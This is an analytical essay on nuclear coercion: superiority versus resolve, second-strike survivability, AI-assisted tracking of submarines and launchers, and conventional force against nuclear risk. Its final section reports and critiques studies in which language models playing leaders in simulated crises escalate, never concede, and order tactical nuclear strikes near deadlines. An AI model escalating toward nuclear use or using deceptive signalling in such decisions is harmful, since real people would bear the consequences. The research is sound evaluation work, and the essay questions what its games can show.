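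Sechser and Fuhrmann explain the failures partly by arguing that nuclear weapons are poorly suited to what a challenger usually wants, which is to take territory, free hostages or change a policy. A weapon that would destroy the territory or kill the hostages is little use for taking or freeing them. Using it would also bring severe diplomatic and economic consequences, which a challenger would rarely accept because its survival is rarely at stake. A state defending itself against conquest may well accept them. This is a version of the argument that defenders tend to have higher stakes.

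Some of their cases, however, do not fit that argument well. North Korea seized the American intelligence ship *Pueblo* in 1968 and refused to release it despite an American threat. Sechser and Fuhrmann say the issue mattered considerably more to the United States than to North Korea. If so, the side with more at stake failed to get its way, even though only it had nuclear weapons. North Korea may have cared more about not giving in to a threat than about keeping the ship, but someone who concludes this only from its refusal is inferring resolve from the outcome.

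Sechser and Fuhrmann conclude that nuclear weapons may help a state deter but do not help it compel. Their data test only the second claim, because they exclude deterrent threats. The data also exclude clashes, raids and wars in which nobody made a coercive demand, so they would miss a state that seizes land without warning and relies on its nuclear weapons to discourage a counterattack. *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, the Arms Control Association's review of their book, gives Russia's actions in Ukraine as an example of this tactic. Sechser and Fuhrmann consider such uses elsewhere in the book, but the success rates cannot show whether a nuclear arsenal makes a fait accompli easier.

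The success rates are also weak evidence about disputes in which both sides can retaliate, because in most of the 49 cases the target had no nuclear weapons. The lists in *Standoffs* include only seven threats by one nuclear-armed state against another. Three succeeded: the Soviet demand that Britain withdraw from Suez in 1956, and the American demands over missiles in Cuba in 1962 and a submarine base there in 1970. The other four failed: two Soviet threats against China in 1969, a third in 1979, and India's threat against Pakistan in 2001.

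The challenger clearly had the larger arsenal in six of these seven cases, all except India's. It succeeded in three of the six, or in four under the looser definition of success, which counts China's agreement to negotiate in 1969 after minor fighting. These cases are too few to support a confident conclusion either way. However, no state with a clearly smaller arsenal made any of the seven threats, possibly because such states did not expect to succeed. If so, superiority affected who made demands, even if it did not affect how often the demands worked.

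### Why similar evidence gave opposite results

Kroenig and his critics disagree partly about which events belong in the data. According to Sechser and Fuhrmann, about 85% of the observations in the crisis database that Kroenig used contain no coercive threat. In 1964, for example, American aircraft flew Belgian paratroopers into the Congo to rescue hostages from rebels, and the Soviet Union denounced the operation. The database lists this as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although the United States demanded nothing of the Soviet Union and the Soviet Union conceded nothing.

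Researchers also disagree about what counts as winning. The United States and its allies drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, which is a victory if the test is whether they achieved their goals. Sechser and Fuhrmann record a failure because Iraq ignored the ultimatum and the allies had to fight. Their definition is better for judging whether threats work, but it is strict enough to count a state as having failed when it makes large demands and settles for most of them.

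*Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, part of an exchange on the world politics blog Duck of Minerva, observes that the superior and inferior sides prevailed at similar rates across Kroenig's 20 crises. This is its most damaging point against him, because it means his result depends on how he divided the crises into pairs and which other factors he included in the analysis. Both choices can be legitimate, since a crisis with several participants contains several contests, and an effect may appear only after a researcher accounts for something that hides it. But readers then have to trust those choices, and Higgins et al. found that other reasonable choices gave a different answer.

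Both sides of this debate assumed that a count of warheads is a good measure of nuclear strength. Logan (2022), in *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It*, argues that it is not, because governments judge the balance by many characteristics of the forces and often have poor information about them. In the mid-1970s, the United States had more strategic warheads, while the Soviet Union had more land-based missiles, many of them larger, so officials in either country could have found a measure that put the other ahead.

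Logan repeated two prominent studies with new data and found that their results depended on how he measured the nuclear balance. He also examined American and Soviet archives and interviews, which showed that leaders interpreted the balance in inconsistent and subjective ways. This is a problem for any theory in which superiority works by changing resolve. A leader's resolve depends on how much damage that leader expects, so a state with the larger arsenal gains nothing if its leaders think they are behind, and a state may back down because its leaders wrongly believe the opponent is ahead.

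Comparing success rates can mislead even when they are measured perfectly, because states choose what to demand. A post on Duck of Minerva gives an example in which strong states demand 90% of what is in dispute and weak states demand 30%. If targets accept half of each kind of demand, strong and weak states have the same success rate. Strength is still an advantage, because strong states obtain 45% of the disputed good on average and weak states only 15%.

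Sechser and Fuhrmann checked whether nuclear-armed states had made harder demands than other challengers. Only 51% of their demands concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72% for other challengers. They also fitted a model that estimated both whether a state would make a threat and whether the threat would succeed, and the result did not change much. These checks make it less likely that selection hides a large benefit from nuclear weapons, but they cannot rule it out, because the territory category includes demands for a border village as well as demands for a whole province.

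Downes and Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, argue that both sides of the debate have neglected this problem. They separate threats by whether the target had a chance to avoid the crisis. When targets had that chance, those that were clearly weaker or less committed would already have stayed out. The states that do enter a crisis are therefore well matched, so their arsenals don't predict the winner, and the outcome depends on what they signal during the crisis. This resembles Powell's finding that crises arise when the balance of resolve is unclear.

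If the threat comes as a surprise, the target has had no chance to stay out of the crisis, so the two arsenals should matter more. In *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024), an earlier draft of the article, Downes and Glaser predict that a challenger is more likely to succeed if it can inflict much more damage than the target can. They report that nuclear compellence worked about 30% of the time, generally under the conditions they expected. The American demand over Cuba may be such a case, because Khrushchev had expected to finish the missiles before revealing them to Kennedy.

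Their argument helps explain how the earlier studies could both be partly right. A large advantage might help in the few disputes where the opponent had not already taken it into account, without changing the average success rate. But a theory that predicts a mixture of successes and failures is hard to refute, and its value depends on whether we can tell beforehand which threats will surprise the opponent.

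### Whether superiority makes a state safer

A state that wins more disputes is not necessarily safer, because it may also come closer to war. Proponents of nuclear superiority often point out that the United States pursued it throughout the Cold War. Debs (2026), in *On Nuclear Superiority and National Security*, replies that Washington could have been mistaken. He is equally critical of the theory of the nuclear revolution, which assumes that the nuclear balance is militarily irrelevant and then concludes that it does not matter.

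Debs therefore built a game-theoretic model in which the nuclear balance matters and a state might be able to escape the stalemate. Even in that model, greater nuclear capability clearly improves a state's security only under narrow circumstances. If the new weapons increase the advantage of striking first, or if the stalemate is fragile, the state may get a better peaceful settlement, but only by raising the risk of disaster.

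A small increase in the risk of war can outweigh a better settlement. Suppose a state expects to get 5 from a peaceful settlement and faces a 1% risk of a war in which it would lose 90. Its average outcome is 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 90, or about 4.1. A larger arsenal lets it obtain 7 instead but also raises the risk of war. If the risk rises to 3%, its average outcome is still about 4.1, and at 4% it falls to about 3.1. Diplomats would see the state getting better terms in every crisis that ended peacefully, and might easily conclude that the larger arsenal was helping.

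This objection is more precise than the one Preble and Ruiz make. They argue that a state needs only enough weapons to retaliate after any attack, and that a larger arsenal alarms opponents and encourages them to build more. They also reject Schelling's view that deterrence and compellence are both forms of coercion. They see deterrence as a form of dissuasion, and argue that advocates of superiority are wrong to try to compel with weapons suited to dissuading. The evidence on compellent threats gives them some support, but renaming deterrence doesn't strengthen their case.

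Preble and Ruiz limit their argument to deterring attacks on a state's own people, territory and forces, where a threat to retaliate is easy to believe. Much of the demand for American nuclear superiority came from the harder problem of protecting allies and places such as West Berlin. Superiority would be most useful for that purpose if it reduced the danger to American cities. Preble and Ruiz acknowledge that this problem drove much of American Cold War strategy and has never gone away, but they don't address it.

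American policy has recently moved back towards larger forces. In 2023 a bipartisan commission of twelve experts, including Kroenig, concluded that the United States needed a nuclear force "either larger in size, different in composition, or both" to deal with Russia and China together. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) responded that nuclear superiority has often failed to bring states the advantages its supporters promised. But the commission wanted such a force partly to achieve American objectives if deterrence failed, as well as to win crises, and a poor record of compellent threats is not evidence against that first reason.

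### How secure second-strike forces have been

The discussion so far has assumed mutual vulnerability. If one side could destroy nearly all of the other's weapons, it could reduce its own losses enough that superiority would matter a great deal and could make up for weaker resolve. Several recent books argue that such a strike was more feasible during the Cold War than the theory of the nuclear revolution allows. *Just Like Yesterday?*, a review of four of them, reports that Brendan Green, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press all found that the survivability of nuclear forces has varied over time.

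Green's evidence comes from declassified records of the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations. He argues that survivability also differed between the superpowers and between types of weapon. An attacker did not have to destroy every missile in the first few minutes, because disrupting the opponent's command system would give it time to find more weapons. Its defences might then stop a small, disorganised reply.

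In *Hope Springs Eternal*, Milne (2017) studied how American and Soviet officials thought about mutual vulnerability. She concludes that the technical basis for a highly durable balance existed by the early to mid-1960s, but that neither government ever reached a clear and lasting consensus that mutual vulnerability would persist. Each kept trying to escape it by building new forces or changing its strategy.

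Milne and Green agree that the superpowers kept competing, but they disagree about how good the superpowers' reasons were. If the balance was as durable as Milne thinks, much of the competition was wasted effort, as Jervis believed. If Green is right, each side was responding sensibly to weaknesses that might have grown. The disagreement matters more for judging policy than for explaining crises, because in either case officials who doubted the stalemate could have believed that superiority would help them.

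Lieber and Press add that a small arsenal may deter an attack in peacetime but attract one in a crisis. The few weapons that the Soviet Union had in the 1950s made a peacetime American attack less likely. Once a war had begun, though, American leaders would have had a strong reason to destroy those weapons before the Soviet Union could use them, and a fair chance of succeeding. Lieber and Press argue that, to be safe, a state needs a force that would survive any conceivable disarming strike.

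China may be the most important current case. Its arsenal was small for decades, but in 2022 the American defence department predicted that China would have about 1,500 warheads by 2035. Milne calculated the results of possible nuclear exchanges between the United States and China, and found that the two countries were mutually vulnerable, but that the United States might still be able to reduce the damage to itself under certain conditions. The American and Chinese experts and former officials she interviewed generally agreed that this mutual vulnerability existed, but were unsure that it would last. China's expansion since then should have made an American disarming strike harder.

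None of these writers claims that such a strike would have been easy or attractive, and they all accept that nuclear weapons make major war between their owners less likely. A leader who expects to destroy 90% of an opponent's weapons still has to consider the remaining 10%. *Just Like Yesterday?* points out that some of their arguments even strengthen one part of the older theory, the fear that fighting could escalate by accident.

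### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

In 2020 Lieber and Press wrote that better accuracy, sensors, data processing, communications and artificial intelligence were eroding the nuclear stalemate. States protect their weapons either by hardening them, for example in concrete silos, or by hiding them. Accurate missiles threaten the silos. AI mainly threatens hidden weapons, because software can search far more images and sound recordings than human analysts could, and faster.

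Speed matters a great deal when attacking mobile missiles. Suppose a satellite photographs a missile launcher that can travel at 50 kilometres an hour, and a warhead arrives half an hour later. If the launcher can drive in any direction, it could be anywhere in an area of almost 2,000 square kilometres. If each warhead would destroy a launcher within 3 kilometres, the attacker would need about 70 warheads to cover that area. If the delay falls by two-thirds, to ten minutes, the area shrinks to a ninth of its size, about 220 square kilometres, and the attacker needs only about eight warheads.

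AI can shorten the time spent examining images, but not the missile's flight time. A missile launched from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, so the attacker would have to fire from much closer or redirect the missile in flight. The defender can also make its launchers harder to find by hiding them in tunnels, moving them at unpredictable times or using decoys. Roads and terrain help the attacker by limiting where a heavy launcher can drive.

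False alarms create another difficulty. If a country had 200 mobile launchers and 100,000 other large lorries, a program that recognised 99% of the launchers and mistook 1% of the lorries for launchers would flag 198 launchers and 1,000 lorries. An attacker could rule out most of the lorries by tracking each launcher continuously from its base, but only with sensors that almost never lost sight of it, even at night or through cloud. Radar satellites work in both conditions, but each passes over a given place only briefly, so continuous tracking would take a great many of them.

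Submarines are harder to find because sea water absorbs light and radio waves. Trackers rely mainly on sound, and during the Cold War American listening arrays followed many Soviet submarines until the Soviets built quieter ones. AI might detect engines too faint for older methods to pick out from ocean noise. But it still needs a sensor close enough to record the sound, and a submarine with long-range missiles can stay near home, where its own navy can look for enemy sensors and drive off enemy ships. The defender can also use AI to plan less predictable patrols and design better decoys.

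The attacker must also find nearly all the submarines at about the same time. If a state has five at sea and its rival has an independent 90% chance of finding and sinking each one, the rival has only a 59% chance of sinking all five, and a single survivor could destroy many cities. But the chances may not be independent, because a new method that can detect one submarine may detect every submarine of the same design. The whole force could then become vulnerable at once, which is the best reason to take the threat seriously even while present methods fall short.

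Imperfect tracking could still affect a crisis. In the base example, a rival with a 59% chance of escaping retaliation and a 41% chance of losing 90 would lose about 37 on average from a war that it started with a successful surprise attack. Its critical risk would rise from 10% to about 21%, higher than that of a defender with twice its stake. A leader who reasoned this way would be relying heavily on the 59% estimate, which nobody could check without starting the war. Real leaders have good reason to distrust such estimates, and a leader who mainly wanted to avoid the worst outcome would not be much reassured by a lower average loss.

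The state whose submarines might be vulnerable cannot check the figure either. If it hears that its rival has made a breakthrough, it may send more submarines to sea, put its missiles on higher alert or allow commanders to fire if they lose contact with the capital. All of these steps make the state harder to disarm, but the last two also make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely, whether or not the breakthrough was real.

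## How conventional force trades military power against nuclear risk

A state in a crisis can choose how many soldiers to send. Standard models of brinkmanship leave this choice out. In them, states compete over how much risk they will run, and an army matters only because a clash might escalate out of control. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, observed that theorists had excluded the balance of military strength largely by assumption. In some real crises, though, leaders seemed to face a trade-off, because the forces most likely to win a local fight were also the most likely to bring on a nuclear war.

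The omission matters for the status-quo advantage because a challenger that would lose a contest of risk against a more resolved defender might still gain by starting a fight small enough to keep the risk low.

### Choosing how much force to use

In Powell's model, a challenger first decides how much conventional force to bring, which fixes its probability, p, of winning a conventional fight. The defender then chooses r, the probability that the fight turns into a nuclear exchange. It might raise r by putting its nuclear forces on higher alert. Adding conventional forces always makes escalation more likely in this model, so the challenger has to accept more nuclear risk to get a better chance of winning. Powell calls this the power–risk trade-off.

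Powell's main result is that the more likely the balance of resolve is to favour the defender, the less military power the challenger uses. The figures below are illustrative and do not come from his article. As in the base example, the challenger values the territory at 10 and both sides value nuclear war at −90. The defender values the territory at either 5 or 20, and the challenger does not know which. For simplicity, the nuclear risk depends only on the size of the attack.

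| Illustration | Small force | Large force |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger's chance of winning a conventional fight | 30% | 60% |
| Risk of nuclear war if the defender fights | 1% | 7% |
| What a defender that values the territory at 5 does | fights | concedes |
| What a defender that values the territory at 20 does | fights | fights |
| Challenger's average result against the less resolved defender | 2.1 | 10 |
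| Challenger's average result against the more resolved defender | 2.1 | −0.7 |

A large attack makes the less resolved defender give up the territory without a fight. The more resolved defender fights back, which gives the challenger a payoff of 0.93 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.07 × 90, or about −0.7, worse than if it had not attacked. If the challenger thinks the two kinds of defender are equally likely, it prefers the large attack, which is worth about 4.6 on average. If it thinks there is a 90% chance that the defender is the more resolved kind, the large attack is worth only about 0.4, so it sends the small force instead. It switches to the small force when that chance passes about 74%.

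Even a challenger that is certain it faces the more resolved defender gains about 2 by sending the small force. In Powell's 2003 model, that challenger would not have started a crisis. The defender's resolve still discourages the large attack, but not the small one. However, the example assumes that a conventional fight does not itself reduce the challenger's payoff. If losing soldiers and equipment reduced that payoff by more than 2, the challenger would not attack.

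The defender could also raise the nuclear risk of the small fight. If the risk rose above about 3%, the challenger would do better to withdraw, while a defender that valued the territory at 20 would still be willing to fight. A conventionally weak state therefore has a reason to make its nuclear forces look dangerous to provoke. Powell uses the trade-off to help explain why states adopt different nuclear doctrines.

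### The stability–instability paradox

According to the stability–instability paradox, two states that make nuclear war between them less likely, for example by building forces that can survive a first strike, make conventional war more likely. Each state feels safer starting a limited fight if it is confident that nobody will use nuclear weapons. In their working paper *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, Kroenig and Trager (2015) find a clear statement of the idea by the British strategist Basil Liddell Hart in 1956, though scholars now associate it with a 1965 essay by Glenn Snyder.

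During the Cold War, American strategists worried that the Soviet Union would feel free to invade Western Europe. Many of them wanted to tie a conventional war there more closely to a nuclear one. They called this "coupling", but it amounted to making the balance less stable.

Powell restates the paradox using his trade-off. He calls a strategic balance less stable when adding conventional force raises nuclear risk more. He finds that when the balance is less stable, very violent conflicts become rarer and smaller ones more common. Suppose the large attack in the illustration carried a nuclear risk of 3% instead of 7%. It would then be worth about 3.1 to the challenger even against the more resolved defender, so the challenger would choose it over the small attack. At 7%, the trade-off is steeper and the challenger sends the small force instead.

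This differs from the older version of the paradox, in which a dangerous nuclear balance discourages conventional fighting in general. In Kroenig and Trager's model of that version, two states decide whether to start a conventional war and, if one starts, whether to launch a nuclear first strike. If either state could disarm the other, both expect a conventional war to become nuclear, so neither starts one.

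Kroenig and Trager tested the idea on pairs of nuclear-armed states between 1950 and 1992. These pairs had 46 militarised disputes, which include threats and shows of force as well as fighting. A dispute was about ten and a half times as likely under a stable balance as under an unstable one, a 950% increase. If most of the disputes were minor, the finding fits badly with Powell's model, in which a more stable balance should mean less low-level conflict. But Kroenig and Trager's basic measure counts a balance as stable once each state can reach the other's homeland with nuclear weapons. Two states could meet that standard and still differ greatly in how steeply nuclear risk rises with conventional force.

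Kroenig and Trager also accept that the paradox can reverse in models where nuclear war starts by chance, though they expect this to be the exception. A conventionally stronger state may hold back because it fears an accident, and its restraint makes fighting more attractive to a weaker opponent.

The disagreement may arise partly because crises differ. Bell and Macdonald (2019) sort nuclear crises into four types, including "stability-instability" and "brinkmanship", based on how strong the incentives are to use nuclear weapons first and how far leaders can control escalation. They argue that no single model is correct for every crisis, and that the conventional balance matters more when leaders can control escalation.

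### When a larger force lowers the risk

In Powell's model, more force always means more nuclear risk. Schram's *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (2025) argues that the risk depends mainly on how long a war lasts. A longer war leaves more time for a false warning, a misread map or an attack on communications the opponent needs for its nuclear forces. Evenly matched armies tend to fight longer, so adding troops raises the risk if it brings the two sides closer to equality and lowers it if it gives one side a crushing advantage.

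The defender moves first in Schram's model. It chooses a level of conventional force, which sets its own probability, p, of winning. The challenger then decides whether to challenge, and the defender decides whether to give way or fight. Once a war begins, it ends at random in a conventional victory for one side or in a nuclear exchange. The probability of a nuclear exchange is

np(1 − p) / (α + np(1 − p))

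where n measures how prone the conflict is to accidents and α how quickly wars end by conventional means. With the values behind one of Schram's graphs, n = 0.04 and α = 0.1, the risk is about 9% when the two sides are evenly matched. It falls to about 3.5% when either side has a 90% chance of winning. Schram chose these values to illustrate the model, and they are not estimates of the danger in any real war.

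A defender that wants to deter a challenge has to convince the challenger that it would fight, and also that fighting would not be worth the challenger's while. It is willing to fight if

p ≥ 1 − αv / (c + nN)

where v is the value of the territory to the defender, c is what each unit of time at war costs it, and N is its loss in a nuclear exchange. The challenger stays out of a war it expects to happen if

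p ≥ αv / (c + nN)

where v, c and N are now the challenger's own. Greater nuclear risk makes both sides more reluctant. The defender needs a better chance of winning before it will fight, while a smaller chance of defeat is enough to put the challenger off.

The effect on deterrence depends on how much the two sides value the territory. Using the values behind another of Schram's graphs, suppose n doubles from 0.03 to 0.06. If the territory is worth 20 to the defender and 10 to the challenger, the chance of winning that the defender needs in order to deter falls from 83% to 61%. If the territory is worth only 12 and 4, it rises from 67% to 71%. In the second case, the challenger has little desire to fight, but it can see that the defender has little desire to fight either.

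Schram finds that nuclear risk makes wars rarer without always making the status quo safer. Sometimes the challenger avoids war by staying out, and sometimes the defender avoids it by giving up the territory. He thinks nuclear risk strengthened deterrence in West Berlin, which both sides valued highly, but may have weakened it in many places outside Europe. Eisenhower relied on nuclear threats and kept conventional forces small, while Kennedy expanded conventional options. In Schram's model, Eisenhower's approach fails to deter in more situations than Kennedy's.

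A defender that intends to fight may also have a reason to use overwhelming force. Schram applies this to Hungary in 1956, where he treats the Soviet Union as the defender of the status quo and the West as the possible challenger. About 30,000 Soviet troops surrounded Budapest and defeated the revolution within about eight days. In his account, a quick victory avoided the nuclear risks of a long conflict. This is plausible, but an army putting down a revolt has good reasons to act quickly and with overwhelming force even when nobody has nuclear weapons. The case is therefore weak evidence that nuclear risk determined how much force the Soviet Union used.

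Schram's *Appendix For “Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance”* (2025) also questions how much control Powell gives the defender over nuclear risk. Announcing that nuclear forces are on a hair trigger is easy and may convince nobody, while troops are easier to see and harder to fake. In Powell's model, the defender can also raise the nuclear risk without affecting who would win a conventional fight, whereas a garrison like West Berlin's affects both.

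Schram's own model has a similar weakness, because only the defender can build up its forces. He acknowledges that some of his results would not hold if the challenger could do so too. A challenger facing a stronger defender might send more troops, which would make the sides more equal again and the war longer.

### Two conditions for coercing a nuclear-armed state

A challenger can win a limited battle without winning the dispute, because its opponent can reply with more force. *Threading the Needle*, a November 2025 article in the Texas National Security Review, examines when the threat of a limited conventional defeat will make a nuclear-armed state give in. In the article, the "challenger" is the state making the demand, even if that state wants to restore an earlier status quo.

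The article argues that the challenger needs a strong second-strike capability and a conventional operation that would succeed while staying within limits on escalation. The challenger may limit where it fights, which targets it attacks, how many forces it uses and how long the operation lasts. If it meets both requirements, its opponent must either concede or escalate towards a nuclear war that would devastate both sides, and the article predicts that the opponent will concede. The opponent can stand firm if the operation is unlikely to work, and can credibly threaten to escalate if the challenger's second strike is weak.

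*Threading the Needle* lists thirteen demands between nuclear-armed states that relied at least partly on such a threat, from Berlin in 1958 to the war in Ukraine. Only five worked, and in all five the challenger met both conditions. Two of the other eight come from the war in Ukraine, which was still going on when the article appeared.

The article compares two Indian attempts to coerce Pakistan. At Kargil in 1999, India could drive Pakistani troops off the heights without crossing the Line of Control, and Pakistan withdrew. In December 2001, after militants attacked the Indian parliament, India demanded that Pakistan hand over twenty wanted men and stop supporting militants in Kashmir. India mobilised more than 500,000 troops for eight months but never attacked.

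India had no small operation that looked likely to succeed. Raja Menon, a former Indian admiral, complained that the armed forces did not have a single helicopter that could fly low over rough terrain on a dark night. India kept its main attacking forces in the middle of the country, far from a border that Pakistan had lined with bunkers and minefields. Capturing even small areas of Pakistan would have taken at least four to six weeks. Pakistan promised to restrain the militants but only partly kept that promise, and it did not hand over the twenty men.

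The nuclear balance had hardly changed since Kargil, and Kashmir mattered greatly to both countries in each crisis, so comparing the two is a good test of whether nuclear superiority or general resolve explains the outcome. However, India's demands were different. At Kargil, it asked Pakistani troops to go back behind a line that both countries had agreed to. In 2001–02, it wanted Pakistan to change a long-standing policy and could not easily check whether Pakistan had done so. The status-quo advantage could therefore also explain why India did better in 1999, and the two cases do not show that a workable military option made the difference.

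The difference in second-strike forces fits the outcomes in both Berlin and Cuba, but so does the fact that the United States was defending an existing position in Berlin and restoring an earlier one in Cuba. The Soviet Union could have overrun West Berlin, but in 1961 it had only four operational launch sites for intercontinental missiles. The article argues that this made American threats to escalate believable. That August, Khrushchev told his Warsaw Pact allies that the Americans might really start a war. Over Cuba, the United States had far stronger conventional forces nearby, and one official adviser estimated that at least 483 of its nuclear weapons would survive a Soviet attack. Khrushchev told a Soviet diplomat to keep his advice to himself when he suggested putting pressure on Berlin in return.

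The American plan for Cuba is also a doubtful example of a limited operation. It combined air strikes on nuclear missile sites with an invasion, and *Threading the Needle* describes it as only "somewhat limited". Kennedy feared that the Soviet Union would respond by taking Berlin, leaving him no choice but to fire nuclear weapons. That fear made him willing to accept a public deal in which both sides withdrew missiles, if nothing else worked.

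An operation is also easier to recognise as workable after it has worked. India's first assault on the ridge at Tololing, in the Kargil sector, failed in May 1999. General Malik later said that India came closest to widening the war around that time. Indian troops took the ridge in June. If they had failed again, a researcher might now list Kargil as a case where India lacked an effective limited option.

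### How safe the defender is from a limited attack

A nuclear-armed defender can lose territory in a conventional attack without either side choosing nuclear war. Powell, Schram and *Threading the Needle* all allow for this, but differ on when the defender is in most danger.

According to Powell, a challenger uses less force against a more resolved defender, so a highly resolved defender may still face minor attacks. *Threading the Needle* argues that an operation small enough to avoid escalation is often too small to make the defender concede, which is more reassuring. Both could be right, since a defender might suffer repeated raids and still keep everything it cares about. But a challenger that wants only a mountain post or an empty island may be able to take it without the defender conceding anything, and the thirteen demands in the article would not include a seizure made without a demand.

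Schram gives less reason to think that a small attack is safer for the challenger. An attack just large enough to produce an even fight may lead to a long war that is more dangerous than a quick, overwhelming attack. In his model, the defender is most vulnerable where it does not value the territory enough to fight for it once it considers the nuclear risk.

In Powell's model, a defender can make a limited attack unattractive by making its nuclear forces more dangerous to provoke. In Schram's, doing so may also discourage the defender, especially over a minor place. Pakistan has tried raising the risk with a posture under which it would move nuclear weapons into the field early in a crisis and let lower-level commanders use them. *Threading the Needle* argues that such a posture makes it harder for an opponent to keep an attack limited. The posture made India more cautious in 1999 and 2001–02,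 but India still fought at Kargil, and in May 2025 it struck targets inside Pakistan.

A defender can instead strengthen its conventional forces so that no limited attack is likely to succeed quickly. Several American officials want this policy for Taiwan. They fear that China could seize the island and leave the United States to decide whether reversing the conquest was worth the risk. China's growing nuclear arsenal would make an American threat to escalate less believable. Stronger local defences could deny China a quick victory, but they would also raise the nuclear risk for both countries if Schram is right about the danger of long wars. The United States would then have to value Taiwan's independence enough to accept that risk, and China would have to believe that the United States did.

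## How language models behave in simulated nuclear crises

All the evidence so far comes from governments, and few crises have involved two nuclear-armed states. Since 2024, researchers have also studied simulated crises in which large language models (AI systems that learn from enormous amounts of text and write text in reply) play the leaders. A researcher can run the same crisis many times, have the players swap sides and read the reasoning they write before each move. In principle, this would be a good way to look for a status-quo advantage.

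Two papers from 2024 started this line of work. Rivera and colleagues, in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, put models in charge of invented nations. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all the models escalated at first. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a US-China crisis with no nuclear options. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises the study as finding that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that their answers shifted when the scenario changed. Developers have long since replaced the models in both studies.

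### Payne's tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) and Gemini 3 Flash (Google) play 21 games of a fictional nuclear crisis, for 329 turns in total. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself.

The two countries resembled the superpowers around 1960. State Alpha had 1,944 nuclear warheads, 16 army divisions and a cautious young president. State Beta had 347 warheads, 140 divisions and an unpredictable premier. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal of its intentions and an actual action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time, and neither saw the other's signal until the next turn.

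The models chose from thirty actions, which Payne scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the opponent's capital and cities. Returning to pre-crisis positions scored 0 and all-out conventional war scored 100. A tactical nuclear strike on a military target scored 450, and a threat to destroy major cities scored 850. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not their scores. After each turn, the side with the higher-scoring action gained territory in proportion to the difference in scores, and a side that got five points ahead in territory won outright.

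Payne also added accidents, to imitate the confusion of a real crisis. Whenever a model chose a nuclear action, even just announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing that choice with one up to three steps higher. The simulation told only the affected model that the change was an accident.

Nine games had no deadline other than a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline between turns 12 and 20, when the side with more territory won. The table gives each model's wins and losses, excluding the three games that models played against themselves.

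| Model | No deadline | Deadline | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 8–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 6–6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 4–8 |

The result that attracted most attention, reported prominently in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), was that 95% of the games involved tactical nuclear use. A game counts towards this figure if either side ever chose an action scoring 450 or more. Two of those actions are threats against cities, so the figure can include threats as well as strikes. The models also chose such actions rarely. Of about 650 choices, Payne counts only 28 that scored this high and did not end the game.

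### Why no model conceded

Eight of the thirty actions involved giving something up, from a symbolic gesture of restraint to complete surrender. No model chose any of them. The mildest action they took was to return to pre-crisis positions, which they chose 45 times (about 7% of all choices). Payne suggests that training may make escalation easier to learn than capitulation, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

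The rules of the game may explain the result just as well. A side that made a concession lost territory and gained nothing in return. A game could end when one side got far enough ahead or surrendered, when both chose all-out nuclear war, or when time ran out, but it could not end in a settlement. Kennedy and Khrushchev each gave up missiles in exchange for something, but two models in this game could not have benefited from such a trade.

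The critical-risk formula shows how strongly the scoring favoured holding out. Suppose a model's only goal is to win, so a win is worth 1 and every other ending is worth 0. Conceding is then no better than mutual destruction, so the critical risk is (1 − 0)/(1 − 0), or 100%, and the model should accept any risk. The rules gave territory to the side whose action scored higher, even if that action was an all-out nuclear attack and the other side had not launched one.

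The models behaved as though more than the score mattered. They apparently treated all-out war as worse than losing, though they still treated losing as unacceptable. Neither Claude Sonnet 4 nor GPT-5.2 ever chose an all-out attack, and in 10 of Claude's 14 games its most extreme action was a threat to destroy cities.

Payne's crisis descriptions also gave both sides strong reasons not to back down. In the alliance scenario, he told each player that looking weak would drive its allies to the other side. In the first-strike scenario, he told each player that its opponent was about to launch a nuclear attack and that the side that hesitated would face annihilation. Such instructions make conceding less attractive, so a refusal to concede is hardly surprising. We would learn more from the experiment if it included a compromise that both sides preferred to war, and if people had played the same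 games for comparison.

### Restraint and deadlines

Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. The median of its highest action in each game rose from 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) without a deadline to 900 with one. In one game, the side with more territory after turn 15 would win a set of mineral deposits. GPT-5.2 was behind when that turn came. It wrote that "there is no future turn to recover", ordered a tactical nuclear strike, and won the game.

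In another game, Claude Sonnet 4 was almost four points ahead on turn 11 of 12. It noted that GPT-5.2 had made a nuclear threat without following it up, and concluded that GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening. It expected a nuclear test at most, but GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy cities and won outright.

Without a deadline, a side that is behind can hold back, lose a little more ground and still hope to recover, but holding back on the last turn means losing the game. The value of conceding falls, so critical risk rises, much as it did for Egypt's leaders in 1973, who found further waiting unbearable. The simulation added a second reason to escalate, because the opponent had no later turn in which to retaliate for a last-turn action. Half of the deadline games ended on the deadline or within two turns of it. GPT-5.2 may therefore have been reading the rules correctly, and its late attacks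 don't necessarily show what it would do in a crisis that continued afterwards.

Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios they came with. These included the one in which hesitation meant annihilation and one in which defeat meant the overthrow of the player's government. He reports that GPT-5.2 stayed restrained even in the first-strike scenario in earlier rounds, when the simulation did not enforce the deadline. This suggests that the deadline mattered, but he gives no figures for those rounds.

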